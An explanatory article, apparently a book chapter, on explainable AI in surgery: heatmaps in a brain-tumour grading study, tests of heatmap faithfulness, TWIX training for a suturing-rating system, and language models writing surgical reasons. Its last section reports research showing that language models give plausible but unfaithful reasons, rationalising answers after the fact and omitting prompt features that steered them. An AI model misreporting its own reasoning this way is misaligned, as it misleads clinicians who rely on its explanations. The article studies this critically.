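The top row shows the published averages, and the other rows are calculated from the study's tallies of individual judgements. Seeing the AI's prediction improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.002), but the further 0.8 points from adding the heatmap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Six neurosurgeons dropped out, four of them after only two or three scans, and the published averages give them the same weight as those who finished. If every judgement counts equally, the improvement is smaller and the assisted neurosurgeons are slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

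Before the neurosurgeons had seen any explanation, the AI's prediction led them to change 44 answers, all towards the AI's grade. Thirty-six of the changes were corrections and eight were new mistakes. The neurosurgeons were somewhat selective, adopting the AI's answer in 38% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, but in only 16% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

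After seeing the heatmap, the neurosurgeons changed only 13 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. In six of the improvements, a neurosurgeon accepted a correct AI prediction after first disagreeing with it. In the other three, a neurosurgeon rejected a wrong prediction after first agreeing with it, which is the kind of error explanations are meant to help people catch. In two of the four worse answers, however, a neurosurgeon accepted a wrong prediction after first disagreeing with it. In the other two, a neurosurgeon abandoned a correct grade that the AI had also given.

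### The three scans that the AI misgraded

The AI may have been right in one of the three cases counted as mistakes. The tumour's label in the dataset was grade II or III, but the AI and all 29 neurosurgeons who saw the scan called it a glioblastoma, and none of the neurosurgeons changed their mind. It had an irregular shape, a bright rim and what looked like dead tissue at its centre, all typical of glioblastoma. Jin and colleagues suspected that the label was wrong or that the biopsy had missed the most aggressive part of the tumour, but they couldn't check because the scan was anonymous. Relabelling it did not change their main results.

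The other two were glioblastomas that the AI had called lower-grade. Thirty neurosurgeons judged each scan, and of their 60 judgements, 50 were right before they saw the AI's prediction, 42 after they saw it and 43 after they saw the heatmap. All eight correct answers that neurosurgeons gave up because of the AI's prediction were on these two scans, so each time they mistook an aggressive cancer for a milder one. In a hospital, a biopsy or other information about the patient might have corrected the mistake.

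The neurosurgeons did notice a problem with the two heatmaps, rating them 5.1 and 4.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for all the heatmaps in the study. However, the two lowest average ratings, 3.1 and 3.9, went to heatmaps for correct predictions. A neurosurgeon who rejected every prediction with an unconvincing heatmap would therefore have rejected correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

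The scan with the 3.9 rating was a glioblastoma that only 6 of 31 neurosurgeons recognised unaided. After seeing the AI's correct prediction, 11 gave the right answer, and 13 did after seeing the heatmap. Most of the others stayed with the wrong grade, and the heatmap gave them little reason to change it.

The AI made only two undisputed mistakes, far too few to show how well heatmaps protect neurosurgeons from an AI's errors. The study was large enough to detect a general improvement in accuracy, but most of the neurosurgeons' judgements were about scans the AI got right. Measuring how well heatmaps protect against errors would require many more wrong predictions, of several kinds.

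### Who asked for an explanation

Before showing each heatmap, the researchers asked the neurosurgeon whether they wanted to see it, then showed it regardless of the answer. Twenty-three of the 35 neurosurgeons wanted it for fewer than 30% of the scans, including five who never wanted it. Another seven wanted it for more than 70%. Neurosurgeons were much more likely to want the heatmap when the AI had disagreed with them. One said in an interview that it was less relevant when it confirmed a diagnosis they had already made.

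This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that the neurosurgeon and the AI share. On the scan with the doubtful label, where everyone agreed with the AI, only 17% wanted an explanation. On the two glioblastomas that the AI had downgraded, 59% and 66% wanted one. If software showed explanations only on request, surgeons would rarely see them when both they and the AI were wrong.

The neurosurgeons' most common general reason for checking a heatmap, chosen by 18 of them, was to build and calibrate their trust in the AI. But the heatmaps did not raise trust on average. Average trust was 5.3 out of 10 at the start, 6.7 after the neurosurgeons saw the AI's accuracy figures, and 6.6 after they worked through the scans. One neurosurgeon said in an interview that trust ultimately came from performance and that the heatmaps were secondary. The surgeon in Florida who had read the validation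 papers took a similar view.

### What the order of the steps conceals

All the neurosurgeons in the study saw the prediction before the heatmap and had already answered twice when the heatmap appeared. People are often reluctant to change a judgement they have made, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this could have hidden some of the heatmap's effect.

The fixed order could also have made the heatmap look more useful than it was. The neurosurgeon could examine the scan again when the heatmap appeared, and some of the 13 changed answers may have come from that second look. Separating the two effects would have required a group that looked again without a heatmap. A second look could also have contributed to the improvement after the AI's prediction, but it probably doesn't explain much of it, because every change was towards the AI's answer.

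Asking participants for an unaided judgement first may itself have limited automation bias. A neurosurgeon in a busy clinic might see the AI's answer along with the scan and never form an independent opinion. The participants also could not consult a medical history or examine a patient. They were a selected group, since only 35 of the 236 people invited took part and the researchers excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was 55% or lower.

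### How SmoothGrad colours a scan

The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, a method that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in 2017. An MRI scan is made up of small cubes called voxels, each with a brightness value. SmoothGrad starts with the gradient for each voxel, which is the rate at which the model's score for "glioblastoma" would change if that voxel became very slightly brighter. A computer can calculate the gradients for all the voxels in a single pass backwards through the network.

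A map of these gradients is usually speckled. The score of a large neural network can rise and fall sharply with tiny changes in the image, so a voxel may have a high gradient by accident. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by making several copies of the scan, adding a little random noise to each, calculating a gradient map for every copy and averaging the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

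Here M̂ is the smoothed map, x is the original scan, and M is the ordinary gradient map, ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score for the grade it predicted. There are n noisy copies, and εₖ is the random noise in copy k, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

As an invented example, suppose the method uses four copies. Voxel A has gradients of 0.9, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.6, which average 0.15. Voxel B has steadier gradients of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.4. In the first copy alone, A looks more than twice as important as B. After averaging, B looks more important, so the display gives it the stronger colour.

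Someone must choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the speckle in place, and too much makes the copies so unlike the scan that the map shows how the model responds to unrealistic images. A neurosurgeon can't tell from the finished heatmap how a different setting would have changed it, just as an anaesthetist using Prescience could not see the effect of its baseline.

### Where, but not what

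A gradient shows that the score is sensitive to a region, but not which property of the region matters. A heatmap might highlight the bright rim of a tumour because the model responded to the rim's brightness, thickness or ragged shape, or to a scanner artefact in the same area.

A heatmap may not show which grade the highlighted region supports. When a model chooses between two answers, anything that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, so the gradients for the two probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign. If a heatmap shows only the size of the gradients, the one for "glioblastoma" is identical to the one for "grade II or III".

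The neurosurgeons noticed this problem without the mathematics. One tried to work out whether a highlighted patch was dead tissue at the tumour's core, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour. "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," the neurosurgeon said. They wanted the sort of reasons a radiologist would give, such as the pattern of enhancement, the swelling and the number of tumours, perhaps combined in a simple formula. To provide these, the software would have to name the features as well as locate them.

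Location alone was sometimes useful. Several of the five neurosurgeons interviewed said the heatmaps had drawn their attention to small additional tumours they had missed while concentrating on a large one. A heatmap can help in this way even if it doesn't faithfully show what influenced the model, because neurosurgeons can then see the additional tumour in the scan for themselves.

The neurosurgeons also used the heatmaps to judge the prediction. One checked whether the colours overlapped with the features they considered important, and became more confident in disagreeing with the AI when there was little overlap. Another saw a heatmap with colour only outside the tumour and said they would not trust such a prediction even if it turned out to be correct, but they were reassured that they could see the system's poor reasoning. Both responses make sense only if the heatmap is faithful to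 the model.

### One method out of sixteen

Jin and colleagues chose their heatmap method more carefully than most researchers do. They compared 16 methods and picked the one that seemed to show most accurately what the model relied on. For each method, they removed parts of the scans, from the most strongly highlighted to the least, and recorded how quickly the model's accuracy fell. They then repeated the process in random order. If a heatmap has identified what the model relies on, accuracy should fall faster when the highlighted parts are removed first. The difference between the two results could range from −1 to 1, and SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.33.

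This makes SmoothGrad the best of the 16 on one test, but does not show that its heatmaps are accurate. Removing pieces of an image creates an input unlike the training data, as with the gaps that Prescience had to fill, so accuracy may fall partly because the image is unusual.

An earlier study by part of the same team, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), gives more reason for caution. It tested the same 16 methods on artificial tumours for which the researchers knew the right answer. Doctors usually read four types of MRI image together, because each brings out different features of the tissue. The team created tumours whose shape always matched the grade in one type of image but only 70% of the time in another. They then confirmed that the trained model relied on the more dependable type. A faithful heatmap would concentrate its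 colour on the tumour in that image.

On average, none of the methods put half of its colour there. The best, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.49 out of 1. SmoothGrad scored 0.03, the second-lowest result. This test used a different model from the 2024 experiment, one that worked on flat slices instead of whole scans, so the heatmaps that the 35 neurosurgeons saw may not have been as bad. A method's ranking also depends on the test. On a removal test in the 2022 study, SmoothGrad scored 0.29, behind LIME at 0.37.

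Six neurosurgeons also rated how well heatmaps from all 16 methods matched their clinical judgement. They found SmoothGrad's heatmaps the most plausible, with an average rating of 0.7 out of 1, but the method was nearly the least faithful on the artificial tumours. The ratings are unreliable because the doctors saw very few cases and agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also observed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap was completely faithful, then accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked.

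That habit would still be useful if plausible heatmaps usually accompanied correct predictions. The researchers examined this by computing a score based on whether the heatmap emphasised the most informative types of MRI image and whether its colour fell on the tumour. For some heatmap methods, the average score was significantly higher when the model was right. But the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single heatmap whether the prediction was right. The same problem affects any attempt to judge an explanation by its agreement with experts.

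### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simpler way to catch an unfaithful heatmap. They replaced the learned settings of a trained image-recognition network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and remade the heatmap after each step. If a heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change substantially as that learning is erased. In another version, they compared the heatmaps of a network trained on images with shuffled labels to those of a network trained on the correct labels.

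Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and the related Guided GradCAM, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers of the network. These methods behaved rather like edge detectors, which trace the outlines in any picture regardless of what it contains. Ordinary gradient maps, from which SmoothGrad is built, passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's later layers.

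An edge detector could fool a neurosurgeon because tumours often have distinct borders, which matter for diagnosis. A heatmap that traced those borders would look clinically sensible even if the network had learned nothing. It may also do well on tests of whether colour falls on the tumour. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM took the top two places in the test with artificial tumours, so their high scores there are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear.

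Passing the scrambling test doesn't prove much either. GradCAM passed it but came last on the artificial tumours, with a score of 0.02. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative heatmaps can do well on such tests. Random speckle, for example, changes completely each time, as the test requires, but contains no information about the model. They also found that scrambling the upper layers leaves some of the network's original behaviour intact, so we shouldn't expect a good heatmap to change completely.

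The test is therefore best at ruling methods out, and it has ruled out quite a few in medical imaging. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) applied it to eight methods on chest X-rays, along with checks of whether the maps located the disease and whether they stayed consistent across retrained versions of the model. Every method failed at least one of the checks.

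### Heatmaps beside biased advice

If a heatmap is faithful and the model's reasoning is bad, the heatmap should look wrong and the doctor should notice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial published in JAMA, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The trial didn't involve surgery, but unlike the glioma study, it randomly assigned who saw explanations and deliberately included some bad AI advice.

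The bad advice came from models with a built-in bias. One model, for example, gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Participants in the explanation group also saw a heatmap on the X-ray, and a biased model's heatmap could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis. This should have been a favourable test for explanations, because the model's reason was as obviously bad as operating theatre 6 in Mrs Alder's case.

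| Advice shown | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Biased advice did slightly less damage when participants saw a heatmap, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a small additional harm to a benefit of about 7 points, and even a 7-point benefit would not have made up for the damage.

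A later trial with chest X-rays suggests that a heatmap can also make doctors quicker to agree with an AI. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. One marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other compared the image with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw the marked area were more accurate than those who saw the examples. They were also faster to trust the advice, whether or not it was correct. This may be because a doctor who has just read a suggested diagnosis is inclined to find signs of it in the marked area.

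Surgeons could face the same difficulty with less time to think. The white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* notes that surgeons rely on mental shortcuts to make decisions under pressure, and warns of automation bias when they use AI. The neurosurgeons in the glioma study could pause the scan, go back through it and compare it with the heatmap for as long as they liked. Even then, the heatmaps helped them recover, on balance, only one of the eight correct answers they had lost because of the AI's mistakes.

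## TWIX: an AI trained to point where surgeons would point

The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours often found that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. One possible remedy is to have people mark the important parts of the training data, then train the AI to highlight the same parts. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tried this on videos of surgery and called the method TWIX, short for "training with explanations".

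Kiyasseh and colleagues applied TWIX to SAIS, a system that rates a surgeon's suturing from video. SAIS judges technique and does not recommend operations, so its mistakes would affect a surgeon's training or career rather than the choice of treatment. The study is still relevant to surgical advice because it measured how reliable the system's explanations were, at three hospitals and for different groups of surgeons. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had done this for surgical video.

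### How SAIS rates a stitch

In a robotic prostatectomy, the surgeon removes the prostate and then sews the bladder to the urethra with about 24 stitches. Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, trained SAIS to rate two parts of each stitch as low or high skill, using video clips that last 20 to 30 seconds. The two parts are needle handling, which is how the surgeon grips the needle before the stitch, and needle driving, which is how they push it through the tissue.

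SAIS learned from clips that medical students and residents had labelled according to fixed criteria. Needle handling counts as low-skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Needle driving counts as low-skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle four or more times while passing it through the tissue, or pulls it back out the way it went in.

All the training videos came from the University of Southern California (USC), but SAIS also worked on videos from St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas. Its AUC at the three hospitals was between 0.80 and 0.87 for needle handling and between 0.73 and 0.82 for needle driving. Some evidence also links the ratings to patients' recovery. The odds of regaining bladder control within three months were 1.31 times as high when SAIS rated the needle driving as high-skill. But when the team combined the ratings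 for each operation, the result was also compatible with no effect.

SAIS highlights the frames that supposedly led to its rating. For example, it could tell a surgeon that the needle handling on stitch three was poor, "probably due to your activity in the first and final quarters" of the clip. At first, the only evidence for such statements was a check of clips that SAIS had correctly rated as low-skill, where the highlights fell on moments when the surgeon gripped the needle again or withdrew it.

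### What attention scores measure

SAIS is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use. It turns each frame of the video into a list of numbers, then updates the lists over several layers by mixing in information from other frames. An attention score is the weight that one frame's information receives in this mixing. SAIS also builds a summary of the whole clip and bases its rating on that. The highlights show each frame's weight in the summary at the last layer.

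A high attention score does not prove that a frame was important, although *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review, calls the attention maps of transformers "interpretable". By the last layer, the numbers for each frame already contain information from other frames, so a high score for the tenth second may reflect something that happened in the third. The score also measures how much of a frame's information enters the summary, not how it affects the rating, so a frame could have a high score and push the rating neither up nor down. Kiyasseh and colleagues used the last layer because they hypothesised that it had the strongest connection with the rating, which is reasonable but needs testing.

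### Training on human highlights

For TWIX, two trained raters watched clips already labelled as low-skill and marked the moments when the surgeon broke the criteria. They practised until their marks overlapped by more than 80%. Where they disagreed, the team kept only the moments both had marked, which left about 30% of a typical clip. A summary for general readers, also titled *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, calls the raters "expert surgeons". According to the paper's methods, they had previously worked on the skill labels, a job done by medical students and residents.

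TWIX adds a small module to SAIS. For each frame, the module reads the list of numbers and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the raters would mark that frame. These estimates can then replace the attention scores as highlights. The team retrained SAIS and the module together to reduce a combined measure of error, or loss:

total loss = rating loss + importance loss

The rating loss is small when the summary of a clip is close to the typical summary for its skill level. The importance loss is small when the module gives high numbers to the frames the raters marked and low numbers to the rest. For a marked frame, for instance, the penalty is 0.11 if the module gives it 0.9 and 2.30 if the module gives it 0.1. High-skill clips have no marks, so only the rating loss applies to them.

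The rating does not use the module's output. Their only connection is that both are computed from the same numbers for each frame, which training adjusts to suit both tasks.

### Scoring the highlights

Kiyasseh and colleagues compared the highlights with the raters' marks using precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters also marked. Recall is the share of the raters' marked frames that the software highlighted. Highlighting the whole clip would give perfect recall without showing the surgeon which frames mattered.

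As an invented example, suppose the raters marked frames 3, 4 and 5 of a ten-frame clip. The software gives its highest scores to frames 4, 8, 3, 9 and 5, in that order. Lowering the threshold for a highlight adds one frame at a time:

| Highlighted frames | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 4, 8 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 4, 8, 3 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
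| 4, 8, 3, 9 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines these results into one number. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each step that adds a marked frame, which here gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.76. Perfect agreement would score 1. On the SAIS clips, random highlights would score roughly 0.3, because the raters marked about 30% of the frames.

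For needle handling, the results were:

| Hospital | Attention, before TWIX | Attention, after TWIX training | TWIX module |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
| St. Antonius | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston Methodist | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

At USC, the original attention scores were about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement with the raters, and the module's were just over halfway. The improvement carried over to two hospitals whose videos the team had not used for training. Some of the agreement could come from timing, since the module might learn which part of a clip the raters usually mark and highlight that part every time. The paper compares the module only with attention, so it doesn't rule this out.

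TWIX made little difference to the highlights for needle driving, where attention had scored just 0.428 at USC. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that surgeons drive the needle in more varied ways, so knowing which frames matter in one clip doesn't help much in identifying those that matter in another.

### Uneven results between groups of surgeons

The highlights matched the raters' marks better for some surgeons than for others, which Kiyasseh and colleagues call explanation bias. At USC, the AUPRC for needle handling was about 0.54 when the patient's prostate was 49 ml or smaller and 0.47 when it was larger. St. Antonius had no such gap, and in Houston the AUPRC was lower for the smaller prostates (0.58) than for the larger ones (0.63). Prostate size describes the patient, not the surgeon, but it can affect how long an operation takes, and surgeons often have little control over which patients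 they get.

The team also tested SAIS on medical students stitching a gel model with the surgical robot. In this group, the highlights were less reliable for men than for women.

TWIX improved the highlights for whichever group had the worst ones. In the comparison by prostate size, the worst-off group's score rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 at USC, from 0.62 to 0.75 at St. Antonius and from 0.64 to 0.80 in Houston. These starting figures don't quite match the group scores given elsewhere in the paper, particularly for Houston, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gap between the groups may not have narrowed, because the other group may have improved just as much.

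SAIS's ratings were also less reliable for some surgeons than for others. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, reports that about 57% of SAIS's low ratings for needle driving in Houston were correct for surgeons who had done 100 or fewer robotic operations, compared with 80% for more experienced surgeons. At USC, by contrast, experienced surgeons more often received an undeserved low rating for needle driving. The team expects such ratings to inform decisions about who may operate, so an error could keep a surgeon from operating as well as misdirect their training.

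### Reliable to whom?

Kiyasseh and colleagues count an explanation as reliable if it agrees with a human one. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that it could prevent the AI from discovering good or bad techniques that people have overlooked. A more basic problem is that agreement with people measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the AI reached its conclusion.

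Suppose SAIS had learned to give low ratings whenever blood was in view, perhaps because less skilled surgeons at USC caused more bleeding. The module could still learn to highlight the moments when a surgeon grips the needle again, since it gets a separate reward for doing so. A surgeon who received a low rating would see two clumsy grips highlighted and practise gripping the needle, but would get an equally low rating if the next video showed as much blood.

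A separate program that had never processed a SAIS rating could get a high AUPRC by imitating the raters well, even though its highlights would have nothing to do with why SAIS rated a clip as it did. The TWIX module is more closely connected to the rating than such a program would be, but the AUPRC doesn't measure how closely.

Plausible highlights may still be useful for teaching. A surgeon can see the extra grips in the highlighted frames and work on reducing them, even if SAIS based its rating on something else. The neurosurgeons benefited in the same way when a heatmap drew their attention to a small tumour they had missed. But a surgeon who wants to contest a low rating needs to know what caused it.

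The raters marked only low-skill clips, so the study could not measure what the module highlights when SAIS wrongly gives a good stitch a low rating, which is when a surgeon would most need the highlights. The module has learned to find faults in clips that contain them, so it may highlight an acceptable movement as a fault.

### Evidence of a link with the rating

The best reply to this criticism is that TWIX also changed the ratings. After the joint training, the AUC rose in five of the six comparisons and barely changed in the sixth. In the companion paper, Kiyasseh and colleagues argue that SAIS may have been relying on irrelevant frames, and that learning what people consider important steered it towards better ones. The attention scores support this, because they moved closer to the raters' marks even though the importance loss didn't apply to them directly. Unlike the module's estimates,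 those scores help determine the rating.

This makes it unlikely that the highlights and the rating are completely unrelated, but the ratings did not improve most where the highlights did. They improved most for needle driving, by 0.03 to 0.04, although TWIX had barely improved those highlights. For needle handling, where the highlights improved a lot, the ratings gained about 0.01 at two hospitals and nothing in Houston. Learning an additional task can make a neural network better at its main one without making it rely on the frames that people marked. The gains were also modest compared with the variation among the ten versions of SAIS that the team trained, whose AUCs for needle driving had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05.

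The removal test that Jin and colleagues used to choose a heatmap method would give more direct evidence. If the highlights are faithful, removing the highlighted frames should change the rating more than removing the same number of frames at random. SAIS accepts clips of any length, so the test would be easy to run, though the jumps in the video might distort the rating. Researchers could test the attention scores and the module's estimates separately. The module's estimates agree better with people, but they might do worse on this test because the rating doesn't use them.

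In another test, researchers could add a small coloured square to a few frames of every low-skill training clip as a false clue, and confirm that SAIS had come to depend on it. Faithful highlights would then fall on the frames with the square, even though no surgeon would point there. TWIX would probably do badly on this test, because its training penalises it for highlighting anything that the raters did not mark.

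### The 2025 framework for assessing explanations

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed a more complete way of assessing explanations. They work at the FDA, but their framework is a research proposal and not a regulatory requirement. It has four criteria, applied in order:

- Consistency: similar inputs should produce similar explanations.
- Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts would point to.
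- Fidelity, their term for faithfulness: the explanation should match how the model works.
- Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

By these definitions, the AUPRC in the TWIX study measures plausibility. To test fidelity, Lago and colleagues recommend deleting inputs, scrambling the model's settings, or trying the explanation method on a simple model whose workings are known. Scrambling would expose a weakness in SAIS. If researchers scrambled only the final step, which turns the summary into a rating, the ratings would become meaningless, but the highlights from both the module and attention would stay the same because SAIS computes them without using that step.

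Lago and colleagues tried the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. They compared two heatmap methods, and Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. They didn't test usefulness, which requires clinicians, and they set no passing score for any of the criteria.

The order of the criteria is questionable. Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, and they drop explanations that fail an early test to save clinicians' time. But an explanation can be implausible because it faithfully shows that the model is bad. In their own example, a flawed model told sick patients from healthy ones using patient information printed in the background of an image, and the heatmap highlighted that information. A strict plausibility filter would discard that heatmap, just as it would discard theatre 6 from the explanation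 of Mrs Alder's score.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Tests don't always settle whether an explanation is faithful, because they can contradict each other. SmoothGrad, for instance, did best when researchers removed parts of real brain scans but was nearly the worst at explaining the artificial tumours. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this can happen even when every measurement is accurate.

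Two of the measures they discuss are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when someone removes the highlighted parts, and sufficiency is how far it falls when someone keeps only those parts. An explanation counts as faithful if the first fall is large and the second is small.

In an invented example, a surgeon fumbles the needle twice in a clip, in frames 3 and 4 and again in frames 7 and 8. The model recognises a fumble only if it has both frames of that fumble. It gives a low-skill score of 0.9 if it recognises at least one fumble and 0.2 if it recognises none.

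| Highlighted frames | Score for full clip | Score without highlighted frames | Score with only highlighted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Highlighting frames 3 and 4 is more faithful by sufficiency, because those frames alone produce the full score, but highlighting frames 3 and 7 is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing them disrupts both fumbles and lowers the score by 0.7. Both results are correct, because the two measures test different things about the same model.

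A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each input a number. It uses those numbers to predict how the score will change when the inputs change, then averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also describe five more measures, and sort all eight by whether they test the predicted changes, the effect of disturbing the highlighted parts, or the effect of disturbing or removing everything else.

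Shanklin and colleagues argue that a set of highlights has no definite meaning. It could mean that the rating depended on these frames, or that these frames would have been enough to produce it. An explanation is faithful only if what it claims is accurate, so someone first has to decide what the claim is, and they argue that this decision should depend on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Regulations and the purpose of the notice narrow the choice of faithfulness measure but don't fully settle it.

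A surgeon contesting a low rating from SAIS would want to know whether the rating depended on the highlighted frames, which is closer to comprehensiveness. An examiner with time to watch only the highlights would care more about sufficiency. But if the measure can vary with the user, a company could test its product on several measures and publish only the most favorable result. Choosing the measure before the test, and giving a reason for the choice, would make that harder.

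### From highlighted frames to named gestures

Two of the researchers behind SAIS, Andrew Hung and Christian Wagner, have since worked with a largely new team on predicting how patients recover. *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition* (Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes Frame-to-Outcome, which analyses the part of a prostatectomy in which the surgeon frees the nerves that control erections. It identifies gestures of about two seconds each, such as peeling, spreading and cutting, with an average AUC of 0.80. The team used 294 videos of 23 surgeons at four centres.

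A second model uses the timing and order of these gestures to predict whether a patient will recover erectile function within a year. In 138 patients, it was right 79% of the time with the AI's gesture labels and 75% with human labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The humans only labelled the gestures, and nobody asked surgeons to predict recovery. *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery*, an announcement from Cedars-Sinai, the hospital where much of this team works, still presents the result as matching human experts.

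Surgeons can learn more from named gestures than from highlighted frames. Longer peeling and spreading were associated with better recovery, and more frequent use of heat to stop bleeding was associated with worse recovery. Unlike the AUPRC, recovery is also a standard that doesn't depend on what the raters expected to see. But these associations have the same weakness as the SHAP results from Bonn. A surgeon uses heat because a patient is bleeding, and the bleeding or the difficult anatomy behind it, rather than the heat, may harm recovery. Li and colleagues suggest bleeding as the likely reason peeling followed by heat was associated with worse results.

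Li and colleagues again rely partly on agreement with people. From 2,484 gesture measurements, they listed the 50 most strongly associated with recovery using the AI's labels, and another 50 using human labels. Twenty-five measurements appeared on both lists, and the sizes of their associations matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96). That correlation overstates the agreement because it leaves out the measurements that appeared on only one list.

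Frame-to-Outcome is a system for reviewing surgical technique, but the team hopes it will eventually warn surgeons during an operation when their gestures depart from patterns associated with good recovery. So far, they have tested it only on recordings, and it takes about 11 minutes to process a 20-minute video.

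## Written reasons from language models

One of the neurosurgeons who found the heatmaps uninformative wanted the sort of reasons a radiologist would give. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such reasons. Given a description of a patient, it can recommend an operation and name the findings that support it, in the vocabulary surgeons use. These reasons are usually plausible, but several experiments suggest that they often include findings that made no difference to the answer, or leave out something that did.

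### How the answer and the reason are produced

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, a neural network uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is, and the software picks one. This process produces both a recommendation, such as "operate", and the reason given for it, such as "because the scan shows a swollen appendix". When the model writes the reason, it has no separate record of how it reached the recommendation. If the reason comes after the recommendation, it only has to fit what the model has already written.

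Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its answer from text that includes both the question and this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model may reach the same answer from the question alone.

Training favours reasons that read well. A model first learns to imitate human writing, including textbooks and case reports in which doctors justify their decisions with standard findings. Developers then train it to produce responses that people rate highly. Raters can tell whether a reason is clear and medically sensible, but they can't see the computation behind the answer, so a plausible reason earns the same reward whether or not it is faithful. Developers also reward correct final answers, but this doesn't test whether the stated reason is faithful either.

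The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes early research from outside medicine. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that they could steer a model's answers with features of the prompt that its explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models rationalised their answers after the fact when given ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between commercial models. The review calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

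### Trials in surgical care

Many of the surgical tests involve tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on each cancer patient's treatment. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board discussed 17 patients as usual and then read the recommendations of two models running on local computers. The recommended first-line treatment matched the board's choice for 6 patients with one model and 7 with the other. In one case the board improved its plan because a model's recommendation mentioned a follow-up examination that nobody had done.

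Other studies compared models with decisions that tumor boards had already made. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found roughly 60% to 70% agreement on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. But 77 of the 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so a model could agree often without being good at choosing patients for surgery. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* found substantial agreement for one model and less for a second, more cautious one.

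Language models' advice also does not always match written guidelines. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the model's advice fully matched German guidelines for 21 of 30 patients and differed from them in a major way for five. It matched for all ten patients with stage I disease but for only five of the ten with colorectal cancer. The advice was about treatment after surgery, not whether to operate.

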